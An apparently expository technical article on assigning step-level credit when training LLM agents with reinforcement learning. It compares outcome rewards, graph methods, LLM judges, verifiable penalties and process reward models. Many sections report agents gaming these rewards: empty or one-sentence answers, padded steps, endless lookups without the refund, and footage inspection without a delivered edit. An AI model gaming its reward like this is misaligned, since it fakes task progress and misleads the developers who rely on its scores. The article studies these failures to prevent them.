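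But *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) points out that outcome rewards also stop working when an agent does well. At a success rate of 95%, all eight rollouts succeed 66% of the time, and the advantage is again 0. The agent then gets no correction for any rule it broke along the way.

### More rollouts

The simplest remedy is dynamic sampling, which samples groups of rollouts for a task until one contains both successes and failures. This takes an average of three groups (24 rollouts) at a 5% success rate and 13 groups at 1%.

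In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried running more rollouts, with a limit of ten attempts, on top of GiGPO and GraphGPO, two training methods that also assign credit to single steps. With GiGPO, success rose from 90.9% to 96.4% on the household tasks and from 73.8% to 81.3% on the shopping tasks. The 7.5-point gain in shopping was larger than the 4.8 points they got by replacing GiGPO with GraphGPO, their own method. A developer who can run more rollouts should therefore try that before building a judge.

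Tripling the rollouts would add about seven minutes to each training round, since rollouts took 217 seconds per round in the experiments, compared with 74 seconds for updating the policy. On a live system, extra rollouts would also cause extra refunds or phone calls. And if the agent never solves a task, no number of rollouts will produce a success to learn from.

### Credit from states that recur

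Different rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as a web page or a spot in front of a closed fridge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which compares the steps that the agent took from each shared state. A step taken at time $t$ gets the value $\lambda^{T-t}R$, where $R$ is the result of its rollout, $T$ is the rollout's length and $\lambda$ is a number slightly below 1 that favours quick successes. GiGPO normalises these values among all steps that start from the same state and adds the normalised value to GRPO's advantage.

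Suppose three rollouts reach the same page, and one succeeds three steps later while the others fail. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the values are 0.86, 0 and 0, which normalise to 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. GiGPO still scores each step by how its own rollout ended, so a good step gets a low value if the agent later fails the task.

This happens often. Early in ALFWorld training, Cheng and colleagues counted 22% of the steps in failed runs as progress, while 65% of the steps in successful runs made none. Their GraphGPO joins all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with states as points and steps as arrows between them. For each state $s$, it finds the smallest number of steps $d(s)$ to success along any arrows in the graph, even if no single rollout followed that route. A step that leads to state $s'$ then gets the reward

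$$R^G = \omega^{\,d(s')+1}$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, and GraphGPO normalises the rewards of all steps that leave the same state.

In the refund task, suppose rollout A looks up the order, repeats the lookup, reads the policy and then needs three more steps to succeed. Rollout B reads the policy straight after the first lookup but later cancels the whole order and fails. After the first lookup, reading the policy leaves the agent three steps from success, while repeating the lookup leaves it four steps away. With $\omega = 0.5$, these two steps get rewards of 0.06 and 0.03, which normalise to +1 and −1. Rollout B therefore gets credit for the better step even though it failed. Cancelling the whole order leads to a state from which no rollout succeeded, so GraphGPO gives that step a low reward.

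| Method | Household, 1.5B / 7B model | Shop, 1.5B / 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% / 83.3% | 71.4% / 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% / 94.3% | 73.8% / 78.4% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% / 95.3% | 78.7% / 80.3% |

Neither method needs a judge or additional rollouts, and GraphGPO's extra computation takes about 0.13 seconds per round. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze, GraphGPO scored 87.0%, compared with 76.9% for GiGPO.

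Both methods still get all their information from outcomes. If every rollout of a task fails, GiGPO's values are all 0, and GraphGPO's graph contains no success to measure distances from. Both also need states that recur exactly, and without them GiGPO reduces to GRPO. If the state includes the conversation, the refund agent's rollouts would soon have no states in common, because a customer rarely types the same sentence twice.

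Distance to success can also be a poor measure of a step's value. For the refund agent, the shortest route to the correct database skips the confirmation, so GraphGPO would favour skipping it. *Back to the Definition* (2026) criticises GraphGPO for relying on a heuristic, and uses a similar graph to estimate each step's advantage as reinforcement learning defines it. It reports better results than GraphGPO on several agent benchmarks.

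### A judge's verdict as the reward

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains computer-use agents on live websites using a judge that scores steps without waiting for any outcome. In each of ten rounds, the current agent attempts 256 tasks, and the system saves the screen and the history at every step. For each saved point, the agent proposes several next actions, which the system never executes. The judge, a prompted vision-language model, receives the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed action's target marked on it. It returns 1 if the action seems to advance the task and 0 otherwise.

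GRPO then compares the proposals at that one point, using the judge's verdict in place of $R_i$. This simplifies credit assignment and makes failed runs useful, because any point in them allows both good and bad actions. But the judge has no access to a click's actual effect, and the reward doesn't include the final result. If the judge gives every proposal the same verdict, the advantage is 0 again.

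PRO-CUA raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark from 27.5% to 42.4%. A rival method that rewarded the agent for matching the actions of its own successful runs reached 34.7%. PRO-CUA also did better on Mind2Web-Live, scoring 34.7% to the rival's 27.8%, but it scored slightly lower on Online-Mind2Web, with 28.8% to the rival's 29.9%.

He and colleagues also trained both methods on the same states, all from successful runs. With the judge's rewards, the agent then scored 36.6% on WebVoyager, only 1.9 points more than with matching. So most of the full method's lead on WebVoyager seems to come from the extra training data that failed runs provide. They didn't compare PRO-CUA with GRPO trained on outcome rewards, so their experiments don't show that a judge's step rewards are better.

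### Asking whether each step made progress

Fan and colleagues add a judge's step scores to the outcome reward. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They don't train this model or give it step labels. After each rollout, they send it the task and a log of every action and observation, and ask about each step, "did THIS step make progress toward completing the task?"

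The question also includes criteria for answering it. In household tasks, the answer should be yes if the agent searches a new place, picks up an object the task needs or uses the right appliance on that object. It should be no if the step has no effect, repeats an earlier one, returns to a searched place without a reason or involves an irrelevant object.

Let $p_{i,k}$ be the judge's probability for step $k$ of rollout $i$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of its scores over all steps of all eight rollouts. The step credit $c_{i,k}$ and the new advantage are

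$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}, \qquad A_{i,k} = A_i + w\,c_{i,k}$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the credit. The minimum of 0.1 in the denominator keeps tiny differences between scores from turning into large credits. Suppose the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.20. Opening the fridge, with a score of 0.45, gets a credit of +1.5, and a step without effect, with a score of 0.06, gets −0.45.

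If all eight rollouts fail, $A_i$ is 0 but the credits are not. Fan and colleagues examined the nine household groups from the first round in which every rollout failed. Steps where the agent went somewhere new, or opened or handled an object, made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the 10% of steps with the highest credit. This early signal probably explains why the agent learned faster. It reached 80% success in validation after 70 rounds, while training with GiGPO took 120 rounds and training with GRPO hadn't reached 80% after 150.

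| Method | Household, rooms seen in training | Household, new rooms | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO + DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are 23.7 points in familiar rooms and 13.1 points in the shop. The gains are smaller, between 2 and 7 points, over GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already assign credit to individual steps. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per household run. The trained agent also finished tasks sooner, so a household run needed over a third fewer steps in the environment than the GRPO run on the same tasks.

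DM-PRM's gain over GRPO depends on the baseline. Cheng and colleagues reported that GRPO with the same base model scored 77.9% on the household tasks and 71.4% on the shopping tasks, which would put DM-PRM ahead by 12 points and 1 point respectively. That comparison isn't fair either, because the test tasks and training code differ. Fan and colleagues ran both methods in GraphGPO's code, which gives the agent a more detailed description of each page. In that setup, DM-PRM led GRPO by 9.1 points on the shopping tasks and by 7.8 on shopping goals that never occurred in training. All of these figures favour DM-PRM, though some come from single runs.

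The paper's title is still too strong. The experiments cover one small model in two simulated environments, and the model started from success rates at which outcome rewards work worst.

### How good scores nearly taught the agent not to buy

In the shop, comparing each step with all other steps would have wrongly taught the agent to favor searching over buying. An untrained agent mostly buys wrong products, so the judge rightly gives most purchases a low score, while searching is easier to do well. In the first round, searches scored 0.46 on average and purchases 0.08, with a mean of 0.20 over all steps. The table shows the resulting credits, assuming a standard deviation of 0.20 and using made-up scores for the two purchases.

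| Step | Score | Credit compared with all steps | Credit compared with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search | 0.46 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Average purchase | 0.08 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Purchase of the right product | 0.90 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Purchase of a wrong product | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.15 |

Early in training, correct purchases are too rare to outweigh the wrong ones. Training on the credits in the third column therefore makes the agent less likely to buy and more likely to search in general, even though it can succeed only by buying something. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds.

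Fan and colleagues fixed this by replacing $\mu$ with the mean score of steps that take the same type of action on the same type of page. The credits within each group then sum to zero, so they can't make buying more or less likely overall. They only favour good purchases over bad ones and good searches over bad ones. In the household tasks, comparing with $\mu$ worked well because the actions that complete a task, such as taking and placing objects, already scored above average.

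A refund agent could fail in the same way. If most of its early refunds are wrong, comparing all steps together would teach it to look up orders and never refund anyone. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the mean score of actions that complete a task with the overall mean.

The fix also discards the judge's information about whether the agent should search or buy, so that choice depends on the outcome reward, which doesn't help when all eight rollouts fail.

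### The judge knows how the episode ended

DM-PRM's judge can see from the last line of the log whether the task succeeded. In the shopping task, the judge is told to treat opening the product as right if the purchase was right, and otherwise to work out which step was at fault. The scores therefore partly divide a known result among the steps, and the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do without an outcome check.

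Fan and colleagues tested whether the judge's scores merely repeat the outcome. Over the first 25 rounds of a run on the household tasks, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%. Steps that had no effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts. This is good evidence that the scores do more than repeat the outcome in the household tasks, but they report no such figures for the shop tasks, where the judge relies more on the outcome. Their main ablation varies the source of the credit, its weight and the wording of the question, but not whether the judge is given the result.

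### Penalties that a program can check

Li and Shi replace the judge with a program. They argue that software can easily detect many bad actions, such as deleting a database or calling a customer outside business hours, but usually can't determine whether an agent is making progress. Their method, RLVP, penalizes actions that break a rule and rewards the agent for meeting a requirement, such as checking a precondition before it acts.

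They explain the benefit through the variation within a group of rollouts. If $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ the score from the rules and $\beta$ its weight, the variance of the combined reward is

$$\text{Var}(O+\beta\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When all rollouts fail or all succeed, only the middle term remains. The agent still learns something from the rules if some but not all rollouts break them.

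On TerminalBench, where agents work in a command line, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with RLVP took 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 after outcome-only training. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so it wasn't simply doing less. It solved about a tenth of the tasks with either training method.

The penalty doesn't work as the only reward, because an agent can avoid it by doing nothing. In Li and Shi's experiments, success fell to zero in every run that used penalties alone. Their full method also needs the credit for compliance and a few scripted examples of correct behaviour, because training can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

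They also tested rewards for progress that a program can verify. In theorem proving, where the program counts the goals left to prove, the agent reached 90% success in 4.4 rounds instead of 7.0. In software repair, the reward was the share of hidden tests passed. No rollout passed any, so they all received the same reward and the agent learned nothing from it.

A cruder rule for giving credit can make an agent perform worse. As a control, Fan and colleagues gave credit to every valid household action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and after 60 rounds it solved 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone.

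Of these remedies, only RLVP is designed for rules that the outcome check misses, such as confirming with the customer before cancelling. A program can easily check that the agent messaged the customer before cancelling, but it takes a person or a language model to check whether the reply amounted to consent. If the developer uses a model, they are relying on a judge again.

### Do a judge's errors average out?

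He and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tolerates a noisy judge better than search does. In search, the agent executes whichever action the judge prefers, so a single mistake by the judge leads to a wrong action. A training update combines judgments of many actions in many situations, so mistakes should largely cancel out. As evidence, they trained agents with two judges, one that approved about half of the proposed actions and one that approved more than 70%. The agents reached nearly the same success rate, 36.8% and 36.6%.

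This shows that a judge's general strictness matters little, which makes sense because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. It's weaker evidence about whether mistakes on particular actions matter, since both judges may make the same ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the averaging argument a precise form. Suppose a judge rewards good actions with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and bad ones with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). On average, a good action then earns more than a bad one by

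$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

In the paper's simplified model of GRPO, bad actions die out whenever $J$ is positive, and noise only slows this down. When $J$ is 0, the agent learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, bad actions take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the direction of learning changed at $J = 0$, as the model predicts.

By this standard, current judges look good enough. In Shang and colleagues' test on desktop actions, the judges passed 65% to 95% of good actions and 14% to 63% of bad ones, with values of $J$ from 0.32 to 0.62.

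Researchers disagree about how much random noise in rewards harms training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier evidence of tolerance came from "noisy" data that still contained correct labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives mathematically that noise worsens the final result as well as slowing learning. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement to training settings, such as a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

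These results on $J$ all assume that a judge's mistakes don't depend on which good or bad action it is scoring. Averaging requires that the errors not favour one kind of action over its alternatives, and a positive $J$ over all steps doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 90% of the refund agent's decisions are routine, and the judge approves 90% of good routine actions and 20% of bad ones. The other 10% are choices between confirming and cancelling immediately. In these, the judge favours quick progress, so it approves 40% of confirmations and 80% of immediate cancellations.

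If good and bad actions are equally common in both groups, $J$ is a safe-looking 0.59 overall but −0.4 for the choice between confirming and cancelling. The agent will get better at routine steps but will also learn to skip the confirmation. More data doesn't help, as with one-sided errors in preference pairs.

Comparing steps of the same kind, as DM-PRM does in the shop, removes one form of this bias. If the judge overrates every cancellation by 0.25, the mean for cancellations also rises by 0.25, so the difference between each cancellation's score and the mean is unchanged. But this doesn't help if the judge scores some cancellations higher for a bad reason, such as a confident tone.

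*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types of error directly by adding known mistakes to a correct checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers with a certain feature did much more harm. Depending on the feature, the model stopped improving early or got worse, in one case even though the checker rarely made the mistake at the start of training.

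Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the studies they reviewed, but found none that measured how a checker's errors affect training on agent tasks. For agents, the averaging argument therefore rests mostly on theory and results from mathematics and code.

### When extra rewards make the agent worse

Even rewards that seem sensible can lower performance. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested them on the updated version of the benchmark. They rewarded each turn by rule: 1.0 for an action that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for any other change to the database and −0.1 for an error.

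| Reward | 30B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Final result only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Hand-set rewards for each turn | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Rewards adjusted to the data | 69.5% | 66.7% |

In the rollouts, lookups were equally common in successful and failed runs, so rewarding them didn't distinguish success from failure. Database changes that didn't match the reference solution were more common in failed runs, yet they earned a positive reward. Modecrua and colleagues then set the reward for lookups to 0 and the reward for unmatched changes to −0.1.

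The drop from 68% to 54% with hand-set rewards is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper attributes about 70% of the drop to that run's lower learning rate, and the runs also differed in length. With 200 test conversations, the 1.5-point lead of the adjusted rewards over rewarding only the final result could easily be due to chance.

Their analysis supports one argument for outcome-only training. When only the final result is rewarded, turns that look the same in every rollout get no update. Of the remaining updates, 86% went to turns with an action that fully or partly matched the reference solution, compared with 48% under the hand-set rewards. An outcome reward also doesn't score how the agent does the task, so it can't favour one style of action for a bad reason. Its mistakes in assigning credit are mostly random, and more rollouts reduce them.

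Training without step rewards hurts agents more on longer tasks. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), a system of search agents got a reward after each turn for how much its answer had improved. Training on the final answer alone lowered scores by about 4% on questions that need one lookup and 15% on questions that need several. The per-turn rewards came from comparing each answer with the correct one, so they were free of the errors a judge model can make.

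More frequent rewards don't always improve an agent's score, even when the rewards are accurate. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how often a text game rewarded the player. With PPO, a method that trains a second network to predict future rewards, the score was 0.41 with a reward about every ten steps, 0.29 with one about every three, and 0.58 with one at nearly every step. With RLOO, which like GRPO compares rollouts with one another, the scores at the same three frequencies were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.55.

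Outcome-only training can also make individual steps worse while results improve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on a multi-turn programming task, the reward for the whole attempt rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns of a similar shortcut in medical conversations, where an agent may learn to ask the patient too few questions if each question carries a penalty and only the final result earns a reward. In programming, a poor intermediate step usually only wastes time, because the agent can rewrite the code. But a refund agent may send money to the wrong person before leaving the database in the correct final state.

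## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

A judge can become less accurate as a policy trains against it, which undermines the argument that its errors average out. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the judge overrates. Once the policy has learned the easy improvements, producing overrated outputs is often the quickest way to raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts well on the outputs it learned from may predict badly on the outputs of the policy trained with it.

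Label noise behaves differently. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, prove that random errors unrelated to correctness or to the score multiply the correlation between score and correctness by

$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the score without noise and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.28, so higher scores still go with better work. But a trained PRM gives the same text the same score every time. If it overrates a confident closing message by 0.3, the error recurs in every rollout that contains the message. The policy also writes the message more often after each update, so the error affects a growing share of the data.

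In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a PRM on the results of 10,000 runs of simulated household chores, then trained an agent on the PRM's scores. The agent's success rate reached 82% and then fell to 70%, while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the decline.

### High scores and wrong answers

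In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested two families of open PRMs for mathematics, one from Skywork and the Qwen PRM that Zhang and colleagues built. They first edited ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measured the average change in score. Both PRMs in this test had 7 billion parameters.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
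| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution should leave its score unchanged, and it nearly did. The last three edits should lower the score sharply, but many corrupted solutions kept high scores. The paper's text says Skywork's PRM handles swapped questions better, but its averages are better for Qwen's, so the safe conclusion is that both PRMs missed many corruptions. A direct search for text that raises the score succeeded against a smaller Skywork PRM but had little or no success against the two larger PRMs.

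Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME exams, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, researchers had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 exams without changing the mathematics. The mean score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the policy still got nearly all the training problems wrong.

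In the earlier test, rewording hardly changed the scores of the ProcessBench solutions. The larger effect after training may be partly due to the smaller PRM, but it would also be expected if the policy had learned a style that the PRM scores too highly and that was rare in those solutions.

The policies failed in different ways. The policy trained on the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM, which checks for errors, wrote one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, then stopped. That sentence contains no error, so its high score was accurate as a judgement of correctness. The mistake was using correctness as the whole reward. A refund agent could score highly for the same reason by promising to look into the matter and doing nothing else.

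These runs are close to a worst case. The problems were far too hard for the small policy, so it had few ways to truly improve. The reward also did not include an outcome check. With a larger policy and easier problems, PRM-only training can improve accuracy for a while before it fails.

### What a stress test can certify

A developer could look for such weaknesses before training. Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps to mathematical solutions, reordered steps, or inserted words such as "clearly", without changing the answers. Across 4,687 solutions and five PRMs, they found no weakness common to all the PRMs. Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM was more sensitive to reordering, which raised its score by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions. Adding words within a step had hardly mattered in Tiwari and colleagues' test,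 so padding seems to work mainly by adding whole steps.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for more harmful edits, which make a correct answer wrong and still raise the score. They sorted edits into 25 cells, by five types and five sizes, and kept the most harmful edit found in each. On grade-school problems, with the mean of the step scores as the solution's score, the search found 44 such edits against the Qwen PRM, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. With the minimum step score, it found one. If a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ changes the mean by

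$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r)$$

If five steps have an average score of 0.6, adding five harmless checks that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75. Adding steps alone can't raise the minimum score. On harder problems, the search still found 19 edits that raised the minimum, but by 0.02 at most.

Finding and fixing exploits in most cells limits the average damage. Suppose that the judge's largest error is at most $\varepsilon$ in a share $\rho$ of the cells and at most $U$ in the rest. Then

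$$\text{average over cells} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $U = 0.30$, the average error is at most 0.048, but the error in the worst cell can still be 0.30. In a simulation with 576 cells, fixing 96% of them reduced the largest error only to 62% of its original value. This gap matters in reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't sample cells at random and may move towards the one where the judge's error still earns it reward.

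Shihab and Afrin also prove a worst-case bound of $\varepsilon + Lr$, where $L$ limits how quickly the judge's error can change between similar texts and $r$ is the largest distance from any possible exploit to a tested one. They have no verified values of $L$ or $r$ for real PRMs, and they call their figures diagnostics rather than guarantees.

How often a policy exploits its reward before training doesn't reliably predict how soon training will lead it to do so most of the time. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy with a higher initial rate of exploitation could take longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on task order, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

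### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a judge's scores to the outcome reward can't change which policy is best, however wrong the judge is, if the added bonus equals the change in a function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and called the function a potential.

Let $h_t$ be the state after step $t$, which for an agent includes the prefix and its surroundings, and let $\Phi(h_t)$ be the judge's score for that state. Without discounting, the bonus for step $t$ is $F_t = \Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1})$, and the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to

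$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t &= \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1})\big]\\
&= \big[\Phi(h_1)-\Phi(h_0)\big]+\big[\Phi(h_2)-\Phi(h_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\Phi(h_T)-\Phi(h_{T-1})\big]\\
&= \Phi(h_T)-\Phi(h_0)
\end{aligned}$$

All the intermediate scores cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that, for tasks that end, the developer must set the potential of every final state to 0. The total is then $-\Phi(h_0)$, which is the same for every attempt at the task. If the judge scores the state after a needless lookup 0.3 too high, the agent gains an extra 0.3 on entering that state and loses it on leaving. The guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, so the developer can keep improving the judge.

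Wiewiora (2011) gives another way to understand the result. For several standard learning algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. A bad potential therefore amounts to bad initial estimates, which the learner can correct with experience.

Progress scores have this form, with the chance of success as the potential. Raw step scores don't, because nothing later subtracts them, so their total depends on how many steps the agent takes. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one assumes more about the task, any other kind of added reward can give a worse policy the highest total reward. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a well-known case from 1998. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving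 away, so it rode in circles.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that anyone using a language model's feedback in reinforcement learning should use it as a potential or justify not doing so. An incomplete outcome check is a good justification. With a potential, as with progress rewards, the best policy may still skip a confirmation that the database check ignores. A developer who wants the judge to enforce such a rule has to let its scores change which policy is best, so the judge's errors can change it too.

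The theorem also assumes that training maximises the total reward, so it doesn't cover methods such as DM-PRM, which add step scores directly to the advantage.

### How summed scores pay for needless steps

Suppose the refund agent gets 1 for passing the database check, plus the judge's score for every step. The judge gives 0.9 to each of the five useful steps and 0.8 to a repeated order lookup, which is harmless. Let the potential at the start be 0.5. The total rewards are:

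| Attempt | Sum of scores + outcome | Potential-based bonus + outcome | Minimum score + outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful steps | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Five useful steps and five repeated lookups | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Twenty repeated lookups, no refund | 16.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

With summed scores, the agent earns most by never issuing the refund. Giving the judge less weight doesn't reliably fix this. At a weight of 0.1, the five useful steps earn 1.45 and the twenty lookups earn 1.6. No single score here is badly wrong, since a repeated lookup contains no error. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task.

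In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat the same critique many times. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and the researchers had to instruct the judge to check for repetition first.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Allowing negative scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent looks up the order (0.8), reads the policy (0.7), refunds the wrong amount (−0.6) and reports back to the customer (0.1). Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which gives 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The agent learns to look up orders and avoid refunds. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed the same behavior in mathematics, where a model learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem.

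The PURE method gives the minimum score to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to later steps. The four credits become −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Every step that led to the wrong refund now gets negative credit, and adding good steps can't offset the penalty.

With a PRM trained on human labels, summing the scores made training collapse after 25 steps. The minimum worked much better. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

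| Base model | Untrained | Outcome check only | PRM only | PRM, plus outcome check on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Both versions that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the outcome check to reach the same accuracy. But the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out what happened later. Every PRM-only run ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it can't penalise a solution for stopping too soon. The policy in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* collapsed in much the same way, though the collapse came later when its PRM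 had been trained without labels. Tiwari and colleagues also used the minimum with the Qwen PRM, but it didn't prevent the one-sentence answers.

### Keeping an outcome reward

An outcome check removes, or at least reduces, the reward for an empty answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, supplying known answers for about 800 of 8,000 training problems was enough to keep training stable and produce the best model in each row of the table. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, nearly all of the 5-point lead over the outcome check alone comes from one benchmark with 40 problems. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more widely across the benchmarks.

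The balance between the two rewards matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's weight, the model eventually started to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and the PRM didn't penalise the repetition. Within five updates, at step 365, the model's performance collapsed.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on agents. Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers. One language model scored the finished edit and another judged every turn. In one run the turn judge kept a weight of 0.5 throughout, and in another its weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. Fine cuts, which involve sound and transitions, were the longest tasks.

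| Training | Overall score | Score on fine cuts | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and judge, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and judge, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The agent kept inspecting footage and often never delivered an edit, even though every task had an outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with the average for the same turn in other rollouts, so extra turns earned nothing on average and can't by themselves explain this behavior. More likely, inspecting footage usually scored above average, so the agent did more of it and ran out of turns.

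Removing the judge partway through training kept most of its early benefit. The gain over outcome-only training was largest on fine cuts, and results on the other three types of task changed little. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to remove the judge after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Another developer would need an outcome measure to know when to remove the judge, and the best moment may differ between tasks.

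### Limiting drift and retraining the judge

A judge is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, so developers often penalise the policy for moving away from an earlier version. Choudhury's training objective is the judge's score $Q$ minus $\beta$ times a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the previous round's policy. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}$$

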